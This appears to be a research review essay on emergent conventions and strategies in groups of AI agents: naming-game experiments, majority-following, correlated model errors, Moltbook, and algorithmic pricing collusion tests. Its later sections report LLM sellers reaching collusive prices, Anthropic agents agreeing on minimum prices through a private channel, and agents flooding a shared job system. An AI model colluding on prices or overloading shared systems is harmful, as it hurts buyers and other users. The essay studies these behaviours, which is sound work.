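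Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct. Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett discusses, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, so on his view the answer would be found there. Dennett accepts that examining the brain in detail could allow better predictions of the next action than either observer makes. But he thinks this would replace their descriptions with a more laborious one, without showing which observer had identified the real belief. Further experiments cannot resolve the disagreement, because the two sides already agree about what the experiments would show.

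### Cognition and consciousness

Whether an agent thinks in either of these senses is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Cognition concerns how a system represents things and acts on them, while consciousness concerns whether it experiences anything, such as whether losing a sale feels bad. An agent might track its rival's plans without feeling anything, and an animal might feel pain without tracking anyone's plans. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett wrote that some computers are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers's account of what people talk to leaves out experience. The separation may be incomplete, since some philosophers think that conscious experience is part of believing something. But a test that shows how a selling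 agent represents its rival would not show that the agent feels anything about it without a further theory of consciousness.

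## Whether the strategy came from the interaction, the training data or people

Two sellers that both charge 14 may have reached that price by responding to each other. They may also have learned the same pricing habit from the same text, or their owners may have told them what to charge. Researchers can investigate which of these happened without first agreeing on what a belief is. The answer affects what they can infer from the price, since a strategy that an owner typed in is no evidence about the agent.

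### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for something. Theorists wrote the standard version for very simple programs. In each meeting, one agent says a name from its list. If the listener has that name too, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list. After enough meetings, all the agents use the same name, although none of them ever sees the whole group.

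Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the simple programs with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which Science Advances published in 2025. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt described a 100-round game between two players and never mentioned a group. It also listed both players' choices and the payoffs from the agent's last five interactions.

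With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the groups settled on one letter by the fifteenth population round. (A population round is enough pairings for each agent to play at least once on average.) The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, groups settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. But some groups favoured a letter even though agents with no history showed no measurable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

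They traced one example step by step, using Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3 per cent. The model responded unequally to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Such differences gave M a small lead, which later interactions enlarged.

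The researchers also added agents that always said the losing name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group with Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They objected in part that the simulation code cuts an agent's list down to the last matched name, which makes further matches on that name likely whatever the model does.

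Their larger objection was that the models had probably been trained on the extensive research on coordination games. A model that recognises such a game may simply copy the behaviour described there. An observer would see the same choices whether or not it was copying, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in their title.

To check whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 of them the rules and asked each model, ten times per question, whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end. GPT-4.1 wrote that rational players would "lock in" to their first success.

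Flint Ashery and colleagues had already repeated the experiment with reworded prompts and with random six-character strings in place of letters. Barrie and Törnberg replied that new labels do not hide the structure of the game. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but it would also have to be a useful model of human behaviour. They conclude that the problem may be intractable unless researchers control the training data. They also point out a similar problem with human subjects, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

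### What the models would have to remember

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the list-cutting rule as a standard part of the naming game. It adds that a pair's agreement can slow the group down, because each member then uses the agreed name with new partners, who may have settled on a different one.

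They then asked the models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was that there were two players. Most research on naming games concerns large groups, so a model recalling this research should have mentioned a group. If the agents had all kept using the first name that worked, as GPT-4.1 recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed.

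A slightly more flexible rule would also fail. Suppose every agent repeats its name after a match and takes its partner's name after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 does almost exactly this in its second interaction, repeating after 99.4 per cent of successes and switching after 97.3 per cent of failures. But when an agent about to say Q meets one about to say M, the two swap names. The number of agents favouring each name never changes, so a mixed group stays mixed. Agreement has to come from departures from the rule, such as giving some weight to older interactions. None of the answers that Barrie and Törnberg quote describes such a departure.

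A model's answers to questions about a game are also weak evidence of how it will play. In the rock, paper, scissors experiments, models correctly predicted their partner's move but did not use the prediction to choose their own. The naming-game prompt required the model to give its choice before its reason, so the model had no written reasoning about coordination games to draw on when it chose.

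Flint Ashery and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that an agent following a remembered script would ignore a committed minority. That is true if the script specifies the final convention. But an agent that had only learned to switch names after failures would also give way to the minority, because it would keep failing against agents that never switch. The minority experiments are therefore evidence against a remembered outcome, but not against a habit learned in training.

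### Predictions that separate the two accounts

*Emergent* can describe a group's convention even if every habit behind it came from training. The dispute is easier to settle if it is about whether agents reproduce an outcome described in their training data or reach one through their particular history of interactions, because the two accounts then lead to different predictions.

| What researchers change | If agents reproduce a known result | If the result comes from their meetings |
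|---|---|---|
| The partner's real choices, replaced with random ones | Agents still settle on the usual name | Agents share at most the name that each prefers alone |
| The size of the group | The same name wins at every size | The winning name can change |
| The game, replaced with one that has no published precedent | Agents fail to coordinate | Agents can still coordinate |

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the naming-game study, tests the effect of group size using four models and eleven pairs of words. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". With "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference, yet groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama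 on "his". The standard naming game can only strengthen a preference that individuals already have. As far as Flint and colleagues know, no similar theoretical model has produced a reversal, so the agents are unlikely to have copied one from the literature.

This is the best evidence so far that the outcome comes from the meetings. Training still matters, and must be why Qwen and GPT-4o respond differently to the same history. People also argue about these words, and developers may have trained their models to handle some of them with care. The models started with unequal reactions, and repeated meetings turned these into a convention that one agent's first choice would not have predicted.

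The 2026 study also bears on whether any of this involves thought, because a table with 1,365 entries was enough to produce the conventions, the collective bias and the reversals. To simulate very large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded in a table how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 histories, including the shorter ones at the start. The simulated agents looked up their probabilities in the table, much like the machine that Block imagined, and the groups behaved very much like groups of real models. These agents could choose either word at every step, so the list-cutting rule cannot explain why they agreed.

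### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Groups can also reach agreement without a reward for doing so. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten models in an even simpler setting. Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each group started evenly split between two options, usually labelled "k" and "z". The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of "all your friends" with their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward.

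If m is the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents supporting it minus the share supporting the other, the probability that an agent chose it was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 per cent of agents support the first option, m is 0.2. When β is 1, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.60, so the option's lead does not grow. When β is 3, the probability is 0.77, and the lead keeps growing.

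A growing majority may not reach complete agreement, because a few agents may keep choosing the other option. Once everyone agrees, each agent still defects with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) defectors. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also fell as the group grew, meaning that agents followed the majority less strongly. The largest group that could reliably agree was therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The measured time to agreement for GPT-4 Turbo at that size comes from a single run.

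The researchers swapped the two labels at random between steps, so a preference for "k" cannot explain which option won. Chance in the early choices decided the winner. But each model already tended to follow a majority before the agents met, presumably because of its training. These agents had an easier task than those in the naming game, because the software showed them everyone's choice.

The same formula describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. De Marzo told the news site ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

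### What models from different developers share

All the groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. Mixing models from different developers should make agreement better evidence of interaction, but only to the extent that the models differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing models' mistakes. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs drawn from 71 models picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random picking. On another set, with 349 models and mostly more answers per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for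 random picking.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. On the 71-model set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while increasing just one model's accuracy by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models) raised it by about 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

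Shared training text is probably part of the reason, but the figures do not separate it from other causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people with nothing in common would also choose them more than a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate on legal questions, with models that answered wrongly picking the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

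Open-ended requests have no tempting wrong answer, so they might be a cleaner test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to such requests, both from the same model and from different models. Its title refers to the idea that these answers are strikingly alike. In its best-known example, the models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They looked at what each answer compared time to and did not find two clusters. They also object that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is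 real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so some of the sameness may depend on how people ask.

Kim and colleagues cite a more direct comparison with people. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. The size of the effect is uncertain, but models from different developers clearly have enough in common that their agreement should be measured against a baseline.

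### Agreement without communication

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that agreement can easily be mistaken for coordination. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, an applicant would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all 20. In the simulation, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews.

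The firms exchanged nothing, but their models read the same CV in similar ways, so a rejected applicant might well suspect a blacklist. Some of this agreement was reasonable, since an applicant who is a poor match for the job should do badly everywhere.

Anthropic saw similar coincidences among copies of one model. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", several agents in a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This happened in more than one run, though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

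In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few. They had no other way to coordinate, and each wrote a program that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This would have looked like an organised attack to the system's operator.

Matching names are evidence that agents influenced one another only if the agents agree more often than they would by choosing independently. Two people choosing independently among a hundred equally likely names agree 1 per cent of the time. But if two agents each independently pick "mvp-game-loop" 60 per cent of the time, they both pick it 36 per cent of the time, and among 30 such agents, 18 would pick it on average.

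Researchers can measure the baseline by running each agent alone. For the two sellers, they could hide the public listings board and see what each charges. If both still charge 14, the model's habits explain the match. If the prices drift apart, the sellers were getting information from the board. In one version of Anthropic's pricing experiment, researchers don't have to infer coordination, because the agents had a private channel and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

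### Moltbook

Observers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, first had to establish whether an agent had written a post at all. Screenshots of posts spread quickly, and international headlines presented them as signs of emerging AI consciousness. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, traced several of the most popular screenshots and found that they led to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

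Anyone with the right access key could post as any registered agent. A person could also tell an agent what to write, or give it a personality that made certain posts likely. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites an analysis of the site's first three days, which concluded that nobody could reliably tell human writing from the agents' own because the site's design did not prevent people from influencing posts in several ways.

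Stewart's checks dealt with false or misattributed posts, but they cannot show how much of a real agent's post came from its owner's instructions. Timing may help. If software wakes an agent at fixed intervals, its posts should be evenly spaced, and a post that falls off schedule is more likely to follow a person's command. But timing would not reveal an instruction written once at the start that shaped every later post. To detect that, researchers would need to see the agents' full prompts or run similar agents without the instructions.

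Training and interaction also affected what agents posted on the site. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents drifted from the roles their owners had given them towards behaviour typical of their training data, and shifted towards the kinds of post that won votes. The drift suggests that owners' instructions did not fully determine how agents behaved. The response to votes is an effect of interaction, although people as well as agents may have influenced which posts did well. A single post about machine consciousness could therefore reflect an owner's prompt, science fiction in the training data and the popularity of earlier posts like it.

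### A cave in an empty world

A shared idea did arise between agents in a small experiment where no person could post. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on the same small Llama 2 model and started without memories or personalities. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, wrote a short summary of its situation, and moved one square or stayed put.

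Some agents began to mention a cave, a hill, treasure and trees, none of which existed or appeared in the prompts. The words then spread among nearby agents, with "cave" and "hill" in one cluster and "treasure" and "trees" in another. Hashtags spread in the same way. One agent wrote "#cooperation" in the first step, a neighbour took it up, and an agent that joined the cluster later used it too.

Because all the agents ran on the same model, several of them might have invented a cave independently. If they had, the word "cave" should have appeared all over the grid, but it stayed mostly where agents were exchanging messages. By contrast, agents throughout the grid favoured two of the four directions of movement, which looks like a bias in the model or the prompt rather than something they picked up from one another. Takata and colleagues did not report a run with the messages shuffled between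 clusters, which would have directly tested whether the word spread through messages.

Training made the model likely to mention a cave in a story about exploring. The software then put one agent's message into its neighbour's prompt, and the neighbour's model continued a text that now contained a cave, which made the cave a shared topic. None of this requires an agent to believe in the cave. Showing belief would take more evidence, such as agents heading for the cave's supposed location and changing course when another agent reported that it was somewhere else.

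Takata and colleagues also gave the agents a personality questionnaire before and after the run. At the start, nine of the ten came out as the same type, but by the end the group had spread across five. The researchers interpret this as individuality emerging from social life. However, each agent answered with its own earlier summaries in its prompt, so the questionnaire may have measured how one model responds to ten different texts.

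## Whether the strategy survives a new partner and an unexpected move

A strategy can arise from agents' interaction and still be a fixed routine. Suppose two sellers keep a high price because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. If one cuts its price, the other should respond, and each should also cope with sellers it has never met. To check the first prediction, researchers force one agent to depart from the pattern and observe how the others respond (a deviation test). To check the second, they give an agent a new partner (a rematch test). Most of the evidence from both tests comes from simulated markets.

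### What economists mean by collusion

Economists often use "collusion" narrowly, to mean that firms keep prices above the competitive level because each would lose more from the punishment that followed a price cut, such as a price war, than it would gain from the cut. High prices alone are not enough, because sellers can also overcharge by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points to an earlier experiment in which learning programs kept prices high even though they had no memory and took only the current round into account. Without memory, the programs could not punish a rival for an earlier price cut, and the threat of later punishment could not affect their choices.

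Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two similar products, where the cheaper seller gains customers but does not take all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller picks its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The researchers measure how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

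Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With 100 potential customers per round, each seller earns 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. An average profit of 32.03 therefore gives Δ = 9.74/11.46 = 0.85, the level sellers reached in the main version of the experiment.

The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the last round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for each price in each situation, and updated one entry per round:

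new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the seller learns, and γ, set to 0.95, is the weight on future rewards. The sellers chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages. But they learned together, so they count as co-trained.

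### Forcing a price cut

Once the prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. In the next round the other seller cut its price too, and so did the first, although it was free to choose again. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first seller lost more in later rounds than it had gained from the cut.

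The researchers also tested what happened when punishment could not work. As they reduced γ from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell from above 0.80 to 0.16. Sellers without memory also made only small gains. Some of the remaining gain arose because the available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Rounding up to the nearest available price would by itself give a Δ of about 0.12.

Two other details are harder to interpret. After a small forced cut, both sellers dropped their prices below the one the researchers had imposed. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that was merely returning to its stable prices. However, the response hardly depended on the size of the cut. From a starting price of 1.78, the other seller dropped its price by about 13 per cent whether the first had cut a little or a lot. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices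 also returned to their old level from all 225 situations. The researchers interpret this as the sellers restarting cooperation after any breach, but a pair of tables in which every path happens to lead to the same prices would produce the same result.

### High prices from poor exploration

Prices can also stay high because neither seller learns that cutting its price would raise its profit. A Q-learning seller experiments mostly early on, when its rival is also choosing at random. In the main version of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a seller still picked a random price 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2 per cent after a million. If a price earned little early on, the seller may never test it properly against the rival's settled behaviour.

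*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarises several studies that support this explanation, including one by Abada and Lambin that traces high prices to how the programs explore. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from programs that could not punish anyone. When Asker and colleagues let short-sighted sellers also update their estimates for prices they had not chosen, prices fell to the competitive level. If prices collapse once sellers learn what the alternatives would have earned, ignorance was keeping them high, so this is one way to test the explanation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that sellers exploring at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

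Another test is to force a price rise, since a seller that punishes cheating has little reason to punish a rival for charging more. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports results for both forced cuts and forced rises, averaged over 80 runs. The sellers answered a forced cut with a cut, but a forced rise also left prices lower than before. The paper concludes that the sellers were reacting to change rather than understanding the market.

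### Partners from other training runs

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, objected that earlier studies had mostly tested sellers with their training partners. A firm would normally train its program privately and then put it into a market with programs it had not trained with. The researchers trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a similar market with 20 prices. The pairs reached a Δ of 0.70 to 0.87 and responded to a forced price cut with the usual drop and gradual return. The researchers then switched learning off and paired sellers from runs that differed only in their random seed. On average, profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there however long the sellers played.

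A seller had learned how to return to the high price after a cut with one particular partner, and the same moves had a different result with another partner. Disagreement about the right price was not the main cause of the failure, since two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond to a cut in quite different ways. The Hanabi agents failed in much the same way when their partners changed.

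Calvano and colleagues had also paired sellers with new partners, but let them keep learning. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again, and the sellers settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, during which real firms would have been losing profit. The test measures how quickly sellers can form a new convention if they keep learning, and what they bring from the old one if they don't.

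Eschenbaum and colleagues also found sellers that passed the rematch test. Each seller could see its own last price but not its rival's. In markets where costs were high relative to the range of available prices, these sellers learned to charge high prices and earned almost exactly the same profits with new partners. But with learning off, a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot react to a price cut. It keeps its price high with a new partner without any threat of retaliation, so this is not collusion in the economists' sense.

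### The retaliation re-examined

These early results came from small tables that learn slowly, and they are now useful mainly for showing what the tests can reveal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied the same market in 2026 using 1,024 trained pairs of sellers. They switched learning off and ran both tests, along with several others, on the same sellers.

The original deviation result held up. After a forced cut, the other seller lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also lowered its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, before both prices returned to their earlier levels. The response was therefore not specific to cheating. As the researchers acknowledge, this alone does not rule out punishment, since a rule that enforces an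 agreed price may react to any departure from it.

The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices reached the same final price or cycle from all 225 situations, so in those pairs they would return there after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables, which had learned nothing, also returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for the trained pairs. This also weakens the argument from small cuts. Prices can return by any route, including one that first drops further, so an unusual route does not show that its purpose is to punish.

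In the hardest test, the researchers checked whether a seller could have earned more by deviating in any way. Since its rival's table no longer changed, they could calculate the best plan against it, including plans that lasted many rounds. On average, a seller following this plan would have earned 17.5 per cent more than it did. The threat therefore discouraged a single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour, but not the best alternative. The sellers had not found that alternative, and they could not find it after they stopped experimenting.

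Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half their sessions, both sellers were already making the best response along the path they followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only a single price change, after which the seller returned to its old rule. They also trained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, and the possible gain shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, and no real competitor could calculate the best plan without access to its rival's table. Still, economists judge the threat by whether it makes deviation unprofitable, and here deviation remained profitable.

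Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the sellers with a scripted partner that cooperated until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut this partner within four rounds. The researchers take this as evidence that the sellers had no working model of an opponent. But the scripted partner was also new to the sellers, so part of the failure may be the same one that appears when sellers are rematched.

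In the rematch, the researchers measured prices instead of profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers averaged 0.669 with their own partners and 0.134 with partners from other runs. If both sellers always charged those average prices, the profit measure Δ would be about 0.86 and 0.22, close to the 0.85 and 0.20 that Calvano and colleagues found before their sellers relearned.

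### Language models as sellers

Agents built on language models can reach high prices without long training in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or cooperation.

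The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, and profits came close to those of a monopoly with the first. The researchers call this collusion, but their definition is broader and covers any high prices that learning programs produce without people designing them to.

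They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19, so Δ = (27.19 − 22.29)/11.46 = 0.43. That is about half the level the Q-learning sellers reached, but the GPT-5.2 sellers took 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

The best evidence that a concern about retaliation affects these prices comes from the GPT-4 agents' notes. The researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the agents' written plans influenced what they charged, unlike the predictions that models made but did not use in rock, paper, scissors. The effect is small compared with the 0.92 markup at the monopoly price, and the researchers also erased the agent's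 other notes each time, which may have contributed. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

Fish and colleagues estimated the agents' responses from prices that occurred naturally, without forcing a price cut. They found that agents tended to charge less after a rival had charged less. With the first version of the instructions, a drop of 0.10 in the rival's price was associated with a drop of about 0.01 in the agent's next price, and the effect faded over several rounds. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment.

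A response that weak would do little to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one drops to 1.63 for a single round, in a market with 100 potential customers, it gains about 7 in that round. Based on the estimated averages, the rival's response then costs the first seller about 3 in total. Agents may respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest, and forcing one agent to make a large cut would test this.

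In another version of the experiment, the researchers told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. An agent that keeps its price high only for the sake of later rounds should then be more willing to undercut. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original instructions. This is only slight evidence against a calculated strategy, because the instruction did not specify how much less later profit was worth. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their plans, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

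Fish and colleagues came closest to testing agents with new partners when they paired agents that had different versions of the instructions. Profits stayed above the competitive level. The agent whose instructions described the benefits of lower prices charged less and earned more than its partner, and the partner charged less than it would have against an agent with its own instructions. So the high prices did not depend on identical instructions, and the agents adjusted to each other. But both agents were copies of one model, and they played together from the first round.

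A rematch has to work differently for such agents because they did not learn this market together in training, so any private convention they form is in their contexts. Researchers could let two pairs settle on a price, swap partners while each agent keeps its notes, and compare the result with pairs that start with empty notes. If the price holds with empty notes, it comes from a habit the model brings to any market. A harder test would use markets that mix different language models, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies.

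### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic saw agents agree on minimum prices in a pricing experiment with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. A deviation test could show whether the agents would have enforced their agreement.

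The version without a private channel is harder to interpret. Anthropic does not say what the matching prices were or what profits they produced, so Δ cannot be calculated. In a market where buyers choose the cheapest seller, fierce competition also leads to identical prices, just above the wholesale price. Anthropic calls the result collusion, which implies that prices were higher than that. Forcing one agent to cut its price could help show whether the threat of retaliation or simple copying kept them there.

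Anthropic's agents sometimes acted alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time.

| Study | Forced price change | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Cuts | Yes, with learning on |
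| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Cuts | Yes, mainly with learning off |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Cuts and rises | Yes, with learning off |
| Fish and colleagues | None | Different instructions, same model |
| Anthropic | None reported | None reported |

### What passing and failing show

An agent passes the deviation test if its response to a price cut makes the cut unprofitable, and a very simple rule can do this. In the earlier example, two sellers pay 10 for an item and both charge 14. One of them could follow the rule "charge 14, but charge 10 for two rounds after the other seller goes lower". If researchers force the other seller to charge 13.99 once and then return it to 14, it gains 1.99 in the first round and sells nothing in the next two. With γ at 0.9, those two rounds cost it 1.80 + 1.62 = 3.42. The rule deters the cut without representing anything about the rival except its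 last few prices.

Passing therefore shows that a threat exists, but not that the agent understands it as a threat. If an agent doesn't respond to a price cut, its behaviour isn't what keeps the rival's price high, at least for that kind of cut. The agent may still have a model of the rival, since a seller that expects a cut to last only one round could sensibly ignore the cut.

An agent passes the rematch test if it does about as well with strangers as with its usual partner. Passing rules out a private convention as the explanation, but it doesn't establish strategy, since a seller that always charges 14 would charge the same with any partner. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' study, sellers that could not see their rivals passed for a similar reason.

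Failure with a new partner is just as easy to misread. Suppose two sellers have each learned to charge 14 and to expect retaliation, but one is used to price wars that last one round and the other to wars that last three. After one accidental cut, the first returns to 14 while the second still charges 10. The first treats this as a new attack and cuts again, so the war continues. Both may have represented their old partners accurately, but they fail because they learned different conventions, as players of the lever game do. A capable agent might need several rounds to discover this, and a rematch without further training would let it do so if there were enough rounds to adapt.

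The two tests are more informative together. If an agent deters cuts from many unfamiliar partners but does not punish price rises, its behavior is harder to explain as a private routine or a fixed price, though a simple rule could still produce it. Calvano and colleagues mention that a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and adding this complication would make the test harder for such a rule to pass. Researchers could force the same cut twice, once after giving the agent evidence that the rival's costs had dropped and once without it. A rule based only on prices would give the same response both times, while an agent that represents why its rival acted should respond differently.

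## What has been found inside the agents

Forced price changes give indirect evidence of whether a seller estimates what its rival will do next. Researchers with access to the seller's network can also look for that estimate directly. The most thorough research of this kind has studied an agent that works alone, pushing boxes around a grid, and there is less evidence about agents that deal with others.

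### Reading, disabling and editing

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model that learns to read one piece of information from these numbers. Most probes are linear, so they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. To choose between several possible answers, a linear probe gives each answer k a score,

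scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights the probe has learned for that answer. It picks the answer with the highest score.

A successful probe shows that information is present in an agent's activations, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose a probe reads a selling agent's activations and correctly predicts, nine times out of ten, whether the rival will cut its price in the next round. The agent may still not expect price cuts. If rivals usually cut their prices after losing a sale, and the agent's input includes the last sale, the probe may have learned that connection itself. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If the second probe does much worse, the network must have processed the input in a way that helps predict the cut. Even then, the layers that set the agent's price may not use the result.

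In ablation, researchers disable part of the network and see which behaviour suffers. Since any damage can make an agent worse, they compare the effect with that of disabling a similar part elsewhere. An intervention makes a more specific change. For example, researchers might edit the seller's activations until the probe indicates that the rival will not retaliate. If the seller then undercuts its rival, the edited state is affecting its pricing as an expectation would.

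### A plan inside a puzzle-playing agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies all these steps except ablation to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in component for simulating the results of its moves. It played well, and did better with extra time before its first move. Both facts suggest planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might have the same effects.

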